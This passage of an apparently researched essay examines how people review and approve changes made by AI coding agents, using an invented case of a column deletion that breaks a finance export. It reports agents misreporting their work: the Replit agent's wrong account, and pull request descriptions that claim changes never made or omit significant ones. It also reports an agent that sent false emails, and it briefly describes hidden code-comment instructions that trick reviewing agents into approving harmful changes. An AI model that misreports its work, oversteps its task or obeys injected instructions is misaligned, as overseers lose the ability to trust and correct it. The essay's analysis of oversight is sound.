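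More reviewers ran or inspected tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written code (65%, compared with 52% for human-written code), but fewer treated a pass as a sufficient reason to approve. That makes sense when the same model has written both the code and the tests, because one wrong assumption can end up in both. For example, if an agent's change is based on the wrong assumption that a column is unused, the agent might write a test showing that its team's application works without the column. That test would pass even though the change would break the finance export.

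The survey shows what reviewers think they do. The question about human-written code always came first, with the matching question about AI code on the same page, which may have encouraged people to report a contrast. Even so, about half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of code. The answers also seem at odds with the Wu survey, in which half admitted to approving code they did not fully understand. The samples and questions differ, so both results can be true, but people may well report stricter standards in a questionnaire than they apply at the end of a working day.

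Experiments partly test this. In one that Rahman and colleagues summarise, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, and varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what developers accepted, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect revisions. Reviewers who asked for more evidence when they understood less would have accepted fewer incorrect revisions.

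Other experiments are smaller or further from the question. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted code slightly less often when it was labelled as machine-written, but that study involved an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, the 28 participants checked code differently when they knew that a language model had written it, and did better on some measures. They were unreliable at recognising such code unaided, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which makes a case for labelling it. The same work warns that people may stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries. At a company like Intercom, where agents drive nearly all the pull requests, people would soon stop noticing it.

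### Why tidy code is easy to approve

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement in place of one's own. People show it with many kinds of automation, and they monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with other tasks. The Wu survey contains weak evidence of this. Developers who found it more demanding to watch agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation was only about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the survey can't show which caused which.

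Fluent code probably makes the bias worse, because reviewers have learned to treat neatness as a sign of correctness. A person who submits code with clear names, consistent formatting and a thorough description has usually taken care, and careful people tend to make fewer mistakes. A model can produce the same polish whether or not its code is right, so neatness is much weaker evidence. Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% described code that looks convincing but contains hidden errors.

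A pull request's description can mislead in the same way. In the invented case, the agent describes its pull request as removing an unused column. A reviewer who compares this description with the 12 lines sees that they match, but has not checked whether the column is unused.

In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but a developer who approves their own agent's work is in much the same position.

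General distrust would not solve this. A reviewer who suspects everything from an agent will reject sound changes and spend as much effort on a spelling correction as on a deletion. Better models may not solve it either. Wu and colleagues recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. If an agent's last 200 changes were fine, a reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be fine too, and so has little reason to look for a problem.

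### Who knows the system around the change?

None of these experiments tested the kind of knowledge that would have saved the finance export. The participants were not working on systems they ran themselves, so they could not have learned over the years who depended on those systems. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that people miss dangers shown on the screen, but little evidence about whether they catch dangers that only an insider could know about.

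Approvers are more likely to know what they asked for than anything else about a change. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, the usual reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, though such commands may come up less often. Together with the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject, this is the best evidence that people notice something the model has missed. Often nobody has written down what the approver wants. But even an approver who knows exactly what they want may not know how it will affect another team.

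Among practitioners who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common reason, given by 40.5%, was that the code might not fit the wider context of the project, including its business logic, undocumented constraints and effects elsewhere. These reviewers evidently see it as their job to supply the context the agent lacks. But they also find this hard, and a reviewer who doesn't already know the context has to find it, just as the agent would have had to.

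So the choice of reviewer matters a great deal. The people who run a service and answer its alarms learn which customers complain, which jobs run at night, and which wiki pages are unreliable. A programmer from another team who is free to review may read code better but know none of this. Being human did not stop the Amazon engineer from following the outdated wiki, or the Intercom engineers from at first taking the warning about the one-line text change for a mistake.

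Even the team that runs the service may not know enough to catch the problem. If a company picks reviewers by which files a change touches, the column deletion goes to the first team, whose members know their own service well but may never have heard of the finance export. The person who could stop the deletion is on the other team, and nobody asks them because none of their files has changed. However, the first team's reviewer might know that other teams sometimes read the database directly. That would be reason enough to ask in the right chat channel, and getting an answer might take five minutes.

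This knowledge can also fade. People learn a system partly by writing it and partly by discussing one another's changes. Rahman and colleagues found that, with AI-written code, reviewers gave less priority to writing feedback and weighing the design, and more to running the code and checking its tests. The researchers worry that companies will accumulate code that no person can explain, although their survey did not measure whether this is happening. Engineers also learn things from running a service that they don't learn from writing its code. But agents, such as the one that investigates alerts at Anthropic, have started doing that work too, so engineers may get less practice.

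An approver may know the relevant fact and still not use it. Grigorev knew that the old state file described his live course platform, and he still approved the destroy command. Anthropic lists several causes of dangerous actions, including an agent that "misunderstands the blast radius", for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. Grigorev made much the same mistake, although he had built the platform himself.

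Human approvers have a real advantage over the agent when the danger depends on something the agent can't access, the approver knows about it or knows whom to ask, and they have time to connect it to the change. For example, an engineer who runs the month-end export has this advantage when reviewing a request to delete one of its columns. When a command is obviously dangerous, the advantage is mostly assumed, and Anthropic's figures show that an automated check does far better than human approvers. The advantage is also assumed when a company sends a change to whoever is free. That reviewer may find bugs, but knows no more about the finance team's schedule than the agent did.

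## Why should a person own the decision to deploy?

Reviewing a change and owning the decision to deploy it are separate jobs, and some of the usual arguments for human approval only support having a person do the review. An agent with access to everything the finance team's engineer knows might review the column deletion better than she could, but that wouldn't mean the agent should decide whether to go ahead.

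Five main arguments support having a person own the decision to deploy. A person may know facts that the model lacks (knowledge) or make different mistakes from it (independence). Someone has to repair the system if the change fails at night (response). Only someone with the right to accept a loss on other people's behalf may do so (authority). If the change causes harm, someone has to explain it, pay for it and face punishment (answerability). Only the arguments from knowledge, independence and response depend on what models can do, so only these weaken as models improve or gain access to more information.

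Monperrus (2026), the most direct critic of human review, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now serve all its purposes at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what has changed. He thinks that people who must review agents' code end up approving it without examining it, while the queue of waiting changes grows. His position paper presents no new data, and its benchmark evidence mostly concerns agents fixing known bugs, which is a different skill from predicting what a change will break. Although Monperrus objects to people reading every diff, he would still reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal accountability.

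### Knowledge

The knowledge argument has two premises: the model lacks some fact that determines whether a change is safe, and the approver has that fact. Tests on live business systems support the first premise, but companies often assume the second without evidence.

A company should write down the facts that people know in advance will matter. If the finance engineer had put the export's schedule in a shared calendar, the agent could have read it before this change and every later one, without anyone having to ask her. But people often remember a fact only when they see the change it matters to. The engineer might never think to record which columns her export reads, yet object at once if she hears that someone plans to delete one.

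An agent could ask her by posting a message to every team that uses the database. The argument is therefore a better case for consulting people than for letting them decide, and it leaves open when to consult them. Monperrus accepts that people should keep control of changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to, but he would have them step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a risk threshold. An agent that doesn't know about the export has no reason to report uncertainty about deleting the column. This case would be caught only by a threshold, such as a rule that a person must see every deletion of stored data.

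### Independence

Two models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or because one company trained both. Monperrus accepts that a model family may be weak at reviewing code in the same ways it is weak at writing it. The argument for a human reviewer also depends on the premise that people make different mistakes than models do.

A second agent's review is less useful when both agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a fault, and a second agent misses one fault in 10. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, 0.2% of changes go live with a fault. But if half the faults come from a blind spot that both models share, the second agent misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 1.1% of changes go live with a fault. Adding a third agent with the same blind spot would lower that only to 1.01%. Adding a person instead, who caught just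 30% of the faults that the second agent missed, would lower it to 0.77%. A weak reviewer can therefore catch more of the remaining faults than a strong one that has the same blind spot as the earlier agents.

Human approval works only if the person catches faults that the agents missed, and one of the few direct measurements of this is discouraging. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers refused only six of the 116 that the automated check let through. Based on their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous to both people and the model. A reviewer who runs the system might do better.

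Companies can get some independence without people. Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several agents built on different models, with specialised models for security. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already do something similar. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), they run several leading models on each proposed change to weed out problems that a model has made up, which waste a lot of time. Tabba writes in *Citation Needed* (2026) that Sashiko, a review bot that runs on many of the kernel's mailing lists, finds real bugs, but on difficult parts of the kernel it also reports bugs based on architectural details that don't exist.

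Comparing models should work well for catching invented details, since several models are unlikely to make up the same one. It works less well for catching omissions, because all the models will miss the finance export if nobody has told any of them about it.

Someone can hide instructions in a code comment to make a reviewing agent approve a harmful change. Monperrus acknowledges that this problem doesn't arise with human reviewers and that nobody has fully solved it for agents. Better models may resist such attacks, but if all of a company's reviewing agents run on one model, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

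### Response

When a deployed change fails, someone has to diagnose and fix it. One argument for human approval rests on the assumption that this requires an understanding of the system that people build by reviewing changes before deployment. If that is right, whoever is on call for failures should have a say in what the company deploys.

However, agents already do some of this work, as at Anthropic, and a person may not need to understand a system in advance if a model can explain it when needed. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still directs its development, received a bug report about code he found too obscure to follow and used AI tools to make sense of it. A test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating back to 2013. But bugs that old could wait while he studied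 the code, whereas a failed payment system needs to be fixed right away.

Research on aviation suggests that approving changes may not prepare people for emergencies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reviews evidence that people lose skills when automation takes over a task, and do badly when a machine hands control back to them at the last minute. One of its cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had spent significant time only in highly automated Airbus aircraft, and lack of practice may be a main reason they didn't carry out the standard stall recovery. An engineer who has approved 200 sound changes without ever running the system may be similarly unprepared when the next one fails.

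Even if agents become better than people at repairs, a company needs someone who can act when the agent is unavailable or has caused the problem. That person must at least know how to cut off the agent's access, which takes less understanding than writing a fix. Some decisions also aren't technical. If a fault is charging some customers twice, somebody has to decide whether to close the shop and lose an hour's sales while an agent repairs it. Being good at repairs doesn't give the agent the authority to make that decision.

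### Authority

Deploying a change can impose a loss on people who had no part in writing it. Under the authority argument, only someone entitled to accept that loss on their behalf may decide to deploy, and a model has no such entitlement. A surgeon may understand the risks of an operation far better than the patient and still need the patient's consent. Similarly, a better model might estimate the chance of a late month-end close more accurately, but that wouldn't entitle it to take the risk.

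People can delegate authority, though. Banks let software approve small loans, and a head of engineering could let an agent deploy any change that affects only on-screen text. But whoever delegates the authority owns that decision and can withdraw it. For example, LLVM, an open-source compiler project, bans agents from acting in its shared online spaces without human approval, but its council has made one exception, for a bot that uses language models to maintain a set of build files. So under the authority argument, a person must own the rule that lets an agent deploy changes, but not necessarily each deployment.

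The argument also rules out many human approvers. The first team's reviewer had no more right than the agent to risk the finance team's month-end. The finance team or a manager responsible for both teams could have accepted that risk. Nobody at an airline can consent for a passenger who might miss a flight because of a software error. Contracts and the law determine which risks a company may impose on people outside it and what it owes them if something goes wrong.

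### Answerability and liability law

After a harmful change, someone has to explain what happened, compensate the people harmed and, in serious cases, face punishment. A model can help explain, though its account may be wrong, as the Replit agent's was. It can't pay compensation or go to prison, and neither could a more capable model. But a human owner is necessary only if these duties must fall on a particular person, and a company can pay compensation without naming a responsible individual.

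The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, works this way. It makes businesses liable for damage that defective products cause to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Some summaries still give the original date of 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.)

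To establish liability under the Directive, a claimant has to show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. So in principle, a company owes the same compensation whether three engineers read the faulty change or none did. The Directive wouldn't cover the finance team's late month-end, because that loss falls on a business.

Deploying an update can also change which rules apply to a product. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, notes that products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. If agents ship dozens of updates a week to an old product, somebody has to judge whether any of them is substantial.

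California has instead removed a defence. According to Vivian Voss's personal blog, a 2025 statute called AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't responsible for harm because the system acted autonomously. The statute doesn't impose no-fault liability, so it can still matter whether they took reasonable care. Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI* quotes Mark Lemley, a law professor there, as saying that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model, depending partly on how the deployer altered it.

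The Directive and the California statute, as described, give companies a reason to be careful, but neither requires a person to approve each change. Companies decide who checks the changes.

The threat of punishment is a stronger reason to name an individual. In ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann warns that developers could go to prison for serious enough problems in software they let models write. He cites James Liang, an engineer who was sentenced to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The comparison is loose, because Volkswagen designed its software to cheat emissions tests, whereas most people who approve a faulty change do so in good faith and are more likely to be fired than imprisoned. Even so, a person who expects to be held responsible for a change has a personal reason to refuse a doubtful one, provided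 they have the power to refuse.

### When the owner has little control

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not directly show the cooling water level in the steam generators, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. A reviewer who sees only 12 lines and passed tests is in a similar position, especially if a manager expects an answer within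 minutes.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Software approvers probably have less protection from blame, since their names are on the change and companies often explain an outage within days.

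Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and her cases come from reactors, aircraft and cars. The incidents with coding agents don't follow a single pattern. Amazon blamed user error in the customer-side setup of Kiro's permissions, whereas Replit began changing its product.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that requiring oversight on this assumption makes faulty systems look acceptable, gives a false sense of security, and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for harm. Green would rely mainly on oversight by institutions instead of individuals.

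The survey concerned governments, but a software company could make the same mistake. It might give its agents wide access because people review and approve everything the agents do, without measuring what those reviewers catch. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, their approval would offer little protection, and they would still get the blame.

Both criticisms apply most strongly when the owner lacks the time or information to judge the change, or would be penalised for refusing it. The managers who set those conditions should also be accountable for them, because a manager who expects 80 approvals a day has more influence over the result than the engineer who gives them.

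### Owning code that nobody has read

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, said he no longer read any of the code his agents produced. He relied instead on a long series of tests and quality checks, though he has since backed away from part of this approach. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) considers what it would mean for a whole company to work like this.

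Seemann reflected that reading code had never guaranteed knowing whether it was correct, although his first reaction had been that people couldn't know without reading it. He sees software engineering as making predictions about a program and testing them quickly, which people can do without looking at the code. He finds no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by models, although he doesn't claim that any such process yet does better than people.

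Some faults would still get through, and Seemann expects courts to hold whoever approved the release responsible. He imagines a judge telling a programmer that the court can't imprison a language model but can sentence him.

It seems reasonable to hold someone responsible for code they haven't read, because people are often responsible for things they haven't inspected, as the head of a hospital is for its operating theatres. In the invented case, the owner could have learned everything that mattered, including that nobody had asked the other teams, without reading any code.

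An owner who hasn't read the code can explain why they trusted the tests, but may need someone else to explain why the code failed. They will probably also be slower to repair it at night. These gaps matter little for a new button color but a great deal for a payment system. Intercom lets an agent approve some changes but still holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for it.

Seemann compares this with Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving software in June 2026, on condition that the driver remains responsible. He expects people to take the risk. Elish's evidence suggests that such drivers will be poorly prepared to take over, so some may become moral crumple zones. But a driver may have only a second to react, whereas someone deciding whether to deploy a change can usually wait and ask for more evidence. It is therefore easier to justify holding someone responsible for code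 they haven't read than for a self-driving car, as long as the company gives people that time to decide.

### What open-source projects require

Two large open-source projects require people to read what their agents write. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, the project's current guidance, makes the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in it and for the contribution as a whole. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify the code's origin and their right to submit it under its licence, but not its safety. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

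In October 2026, the Linux kernel changed its rule on disclosing AI use but kept its rule on responsibility. Until then, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag to changes they made with AI. According to Linux Stans, only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Senior maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the current guidance no longer mentions it. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people learn from a policy what the project expects, even if some of them ignore it. Torvalds answered that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

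The duty to review AI-generated code may be as hard to enforce as the tag was, since nobody can see whether a contributor has read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who offered to write the policy down, didn't commit to enforcing it. However, a maintainer can ask about a change, and someone who doesn't understand it will struggle to answer. LLVM also expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work, and discourages them from simply passing a reviewer's comments to a model. It treats the contributor as the author, fully accountable for the change.

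LLVM's rule is meant mainly to protect its maintainers' time. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied the rule, describes a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. The policy's basic test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, so a harmless but pointless change would fail.

These projects also assign responsibility at an earlier step than a company does when it names an owner for a deployment. A kernel contributor answers to the maintainers, who decide whether to merge the change, but a bank that runs Linux decides for itself when to install the new version. The contributor has to understand the code but can't know what every bank's systems depend on. The person who approves the upgrade at the bank has to know what that bank's systems depend on, though they may never see the code.

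## What does the approver need to know?

An approver can let a change go ahead, refuse it, ask for a different version or wait. A fact is worth collecting if some possible answer would move the approver from one of these options to another. The date of the next month-end could do that, but the formatting of the 12 lines could not. By this test, an approver needs answers to nine questions:

- What is the change for? The original request is a better source than the agent's restatement of it. An approver who knows the purpose can tell when a safer change would serve it just as well.
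- What depends on the parts it alters? Engineers trace this through change impact analysis.
- Which data and permissions does it alter? The diff usually shows this for code. For infrastructure, a tool can list the effects in advance.
- What is the worst plausible outcome, and who would bear it? Somebody has to take each dependent system and ask what would happen if it stopped, or if it kept running on wrong data.
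- Can anyone undo the change, and how fast? The most reliable answer is a time that somebody measured in a rehearsal.
- How would anyone notice the harm? The answer should name an alert or a person, and estimate the delay.
- Why now? The requester knows whether there is a deadline, and a calendar shows what else is happening that week.
- Who tested what? The automated checks leave a record of which tests ran and on which version of the code.
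- What does nobody know yet? This is whatever the other eight answers leave blank.

For a spelling correction, most of the answers are "nothing" or "nobody", and the approver can get through the list in seconds.

### Following a change through the code

Change impact analysis starts from the edited parts, which researchers call the seed, and works outward. In their larger study, Stengg and colleagues built a program that collects everything directly connected to the seed. If a programmer edits a method (a named block of code that other code can run), the program lists the methods that run it or that it runs. If a programmer edits a stored value, the program lists every method that reads or writes it. A model then removes entries that look unaffected and adds any that seem to be missing.

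Tracing connections alone found an average of 23.5% of the parts that had to change, and only 15.8% of the parts it listed needed changing. The best version, in which three agents refined the list, raised those figures to 33.8% and 32.9%. Part of the shortfall comes from stopping the search after one step. A fuller analysis would repeat the search from each part it finds, but the list grows quickly. If every part has five dependents, three steps produce a list of 155, and somebody has to work out which ones matter.

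These percentages also depend on an uncertain answer key. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 commits, any two researchers' lists of affected parts overlapped by only 51% on average. The answer key includes only parts that programmers edited in the same commit, so it omits any part that a change broke but nobody fixed at the time.

Even a perfect search of the code would miss some programs that depend on a column, because some programs assemble their database queries while they run, and the column's full name may appear nowhere in their code. Deleting a column can also cause errors even if no code refers to it. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a guide for the engineers of a code-hosting platform, explains that the application stores a copy of the table's structure when it starts, so instances that are already running still rely on the column.

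The database keeps its own record of dependencies, which catches some of what a code search misses. *Dependency Tracking*, in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, explains that users can't delete an object while other objects in the database depend on it. But Lane (2016), in *Document that dependency tracking doesn't consider function bodies*, points out that this protection doesn't cover the code inside functions stored in the database. It doesn't cover queries from other machines either, so PostgreSQL would delete the finance export's column without a warning.

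### Evidence from the live system

Records of what runs can fill many of these gaps. A query log lists the queries that reached the database and the accounts that sent them. A request trace records every service that handled a particular request, such as a customer's payment. An ownership register lists the team responsible for each service or scheduled job. In the invented case, the query log would show an unfamiliar account reading the table on the last day of each month. The register would show that the account belongs to the finance export's team, so the approver would know whom to ask.

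The log has to cover at least 31 days to show a month-end job, and more than a year to show an annual audit. Searching it for the column's name will miss an export that copies every column without naming them.

Google and Meta have automated this kind of search for things they want to delete. Norman (2023) describes a Google system that combines a map of which programs use which code with a log of when each internal program last ran. It submits over 1,000 proposed deletions a week for review. The system doesn't count test runs as use, because tests keep running code that nothing else uses. Some programs run in places where Google can't log them, so engineers have to mark them as exceptions by hand.

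Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes a system that deletes unused data without waiting for a person to approve it. The system first checks that no code refers to a type of data and that production systems no longer read it. It then notifies the responsible team, waits, and blocks all reads and writes for a set period before deleting anything, so anyone who still needs the data gets an error while it exists. Meta says the system removed 12.8 million types of data in a year and that engineers rarely find one wrongly classed as unused, but gives no count of these errors.

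The opposite error, keeping data that nobody uses, is more common. A forgotten script that mentions the data is enough to prevent deletion, even if nobody runs the script. Meta therefore has a companion system that removes dead code, described in *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023).

Meta's procedure would protect the finance export, though the notice wouldn't help because it would go to the first team, which owns the column and believes nobody uses it. The count of production reads might reveal the export. If it didn't, the block would reveal it, as long as the block lasted through a month-end.

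### Infrastructure plans

Changes to servers, networks and whole databases are easier to preview because an infrastructure plan lists the resources a change will create, update or destroy. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how Terraform, the tool involved in Grigorev's accident, produces this plan. Terraform reads the current state of the resources it manages, compares it with the written configuration, and works out which actions would make the two match.

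A plan can show an effect that isn't apparent from the diff. In a worked example from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer changes one value that the configuration passes to a resource. The diff looks like an ordinary edit, but the plan ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform can't update that resource in place, so it has to delete it and create another. The resource in the example only generates a random name, but if it were a database, approving the change would mean losing its contents.

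A plan is reliable only if the record it starts from is complete, and Grigorev's record was missing at first. Once the record was back, he believed that the destroy command would remove only the newly created duplicates. Terraform can save a destroy plan for someone to read before running it, and reading one could have saved his database, because the plan would have listed the production database among the items to be destroyed.

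Plans can also go out of date, because someone else may change the system between the preview and the deployment. HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. A team can instead save the plan the approver read and apply exactly that one. Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt, so the approver has to read it beforehand. The approver may still not see every value, since Terraform hides passwords and marks some values as known only after the change.

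A plan lists resources but doesn't show who uses them. An abandoned test database and the one that holds every customer's orders can each appear as one resource to destroy. A plan might not show the column removal at all, because the column is inside a database that Terraform would leave in place. For that kind of change, the nearest equivalent to a plan is to run the script on a recent copy of the live database and then run the jobs that depend on it.

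### Filling in the list for the column

Suppose the approver of the column removal starts with the agent's description and then looks elsewhere for the answers.

| Question | In the agent's description | After checking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove an unused column | Tidiness; nobody needs the space |
| Dependents | None in the team's code | The finance export, once a month |
| Data and permissions altered | One column | One column, whose values exist elsewhere only in backups |
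| Worst outcome, and for whom | Not mentioned | For finance, a late month-end or books closed on a file with a gap |
| Undoing it | Revert the pull request | Six hours from a backup, without anything written since |
| Noticing the harm | Not mentioned | Tomorrow at the earliest; no alert if the file has a gap |
| Why now | Not mentioned | No deadline, and the month closes tomorrow |
| Tests | All pass | All pass, but none runs the export |
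| Still unknown | Not mentioned | Whether anything reads the column only once a year |

The agent's answers support removing the column. The other answers support waiting, largely because there is no deadline. Suppose a late month-end would cost the company $20,000, and waiting would cost $100 in extra work. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone still needs the column is above 0.5%, so even a team that is 99% sure nobody needs it should wait. The choice would be less clear if the company were legally required to erase the data by Friday. Finance might then have to run its export early or manage without the column.

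If there is no such duty, the approver can refuse the deletion and ask for a slower version that stops using the column, waits until one month-end has passed, and then removes it.

1. Nobody touches the column until finance has closed the current month.
2. The export's team changes the export so that it no longer reads the column. If finance can't do without the values, they have to move somewhere else first, or the column stays.
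3. The first team withdraws permission to read the column but keeps the data. In PostgreSQL, an export that copies every column would then normally stop with an error, which is better than a file with a gap.
4. Finance runs the next month-end while someone stands by to restore the permission. That takes minutes instead of six hours.
5. If nothing fails, the team archives the column's values, tests that it can restore them, and submits the original 12 lines for a new approval.

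The remaining unknown is whether an annual audit will need the column. If one does, someone can recover the values from the archive, which costs very little to keep for a year.

GitLab spreads the removal of a column over three releases for similar reasons. The first release tells the application to ignore the column, the second deletes it, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. GitLab says it does this because deleting a column is destructive and hard to roll back. It expanded this explanation after a production incident, according to GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*. But the sequence is designed to protect GitLab's own application. It wouldn't protect the finance export, because telling one application to ignore a column doesn't stop anything else from reading it. The slower version therefore includes a period when the column exists but nobody can read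 it.

### What reviewers get

Some teams already give reviewers part of this list. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team in Google's Office of the CTO that attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, explaining what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. Boonstra says the guides help reviewers concentrate on what matters, but doesn't report any measurement of this. As described, the guides don't cover how to undo a change, why it should happen now or who would bear the harm.

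Boonstra also recounts an accident that a guide of this kind might not have prevented. Boonstra asked an agent running with automatic approval to create a button. The agent clicked the new button, connected to an old email agent that nobody had removed, and sent false emails to 50 colleagues. A guide to the code would have described the button, but the important fact was that the old email agent still worked.

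Still, even a mediocre AI-written guide can improve on what reviewers used to get. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which 34% of pull requests had no description. It also cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, which suggests that such help can draw attention to whatever is easiest to spot.

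Agents' descriptions mostly match their code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The score was based on whether the description's length suited the amount of code, whether the agent had edited the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score caught 55% of the mismatched descriptions, and 74% of those it flagged were real mismatches. The true rate is therefore probably a little above 1.7%. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used different measures of similarity and also found that descriptions closely matched the diffs.

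Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the work by leaving out significant changes. This is more dangerous for an approver, because an unannounced change may do harm, while a claimed change that was never made is often harmless. Among pull requests that reorganised existing code, understatement was the most common fault, at 40.5%.

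Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from one agent, which makes it weaker evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and "work in progress" markers. Mismatched pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but projects accepted about 62% of those from other agents despite their misleading descriptions.

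Agents also differ in how they present their work. According to *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), OpenAI's Codex was the only one of five agents that often used headings and lists, while Claude Code and Copilot wrote at length. Headings and lists probably make a description easier to read, but they don't make it more complete. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises the companies that build agents to have them explain the intent and scope of the whole change, and the reasons for it, rather than simply combine the commit messages.

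None of these measures tests whether a description is right about anything outside the diff. The description of the column removal would pass all three of Gong and colleagues' checks, even though it wrongly calls the column "unused".

### Where each answer should come from

Reviewers say they want more evidence before they approve AI-written code, but more text from the same agent won't necessarily provide any. An author's summary usually has the same gaps as the author's work, whether the author is an agent or a person. A second model that writes a guide from the same diff has no more information to work from.

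Whoever requested the change should explain its purpose and why it is needed now. The tools that produced the plan and the test results should show what the change alters and which tests ran. To find out what depends on the changed software, the approver needs live records and the teams named in them. Those teams should also describe the worst outcome, since they would suffer it. The people who run the backups should say how long undoing the change would take, since an agent can be wrong about this, as Replit's was.

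The agent that wrote a change is the best source for what it didn't check. Its statement "I did not look at the query logs" deserves more trust than "nobody uses this column", because it has little reason to invent a gap in its own work. A team could require its agents to list what they didn't check in every change description. The list will be incomplete, since an agent that didn't consider month-ends won't mention them, but every entry gives the approver something to ask about.

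Agents can still do most of the collecting, because the source of a fact matters more than who types it. If an agent writes that the log shows no reads in 45 days and attaches the query, the approver or another agent can run the query again. Kamalı and colleagues propose a system built on this principle, although they haven't tested it. Separate agents would examine whether a change meets the request, how likely it is to contain bugs, what it affects and how it behaves when it runs. Each claim in the resulting summary would link to the analysis behind it. The links would make claims easier to check but wouldn't ensure that they were complete. For example, a summary could link accurately to a code search that found no references and still leave out the finance export.

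All of this has to be short enough to read. Norman found it hard to write good descriptions for Google's automated deletions, because reviewers lack background if the description is very short and don't bother to read it if it is very long. Google settled on a concise description with links to the details. For the column, three facts would have been enough: the finance export reads it every month-end, restoring it takes six hours, and nobody needs it gone this week.

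## How much review can people do as changes multiply?

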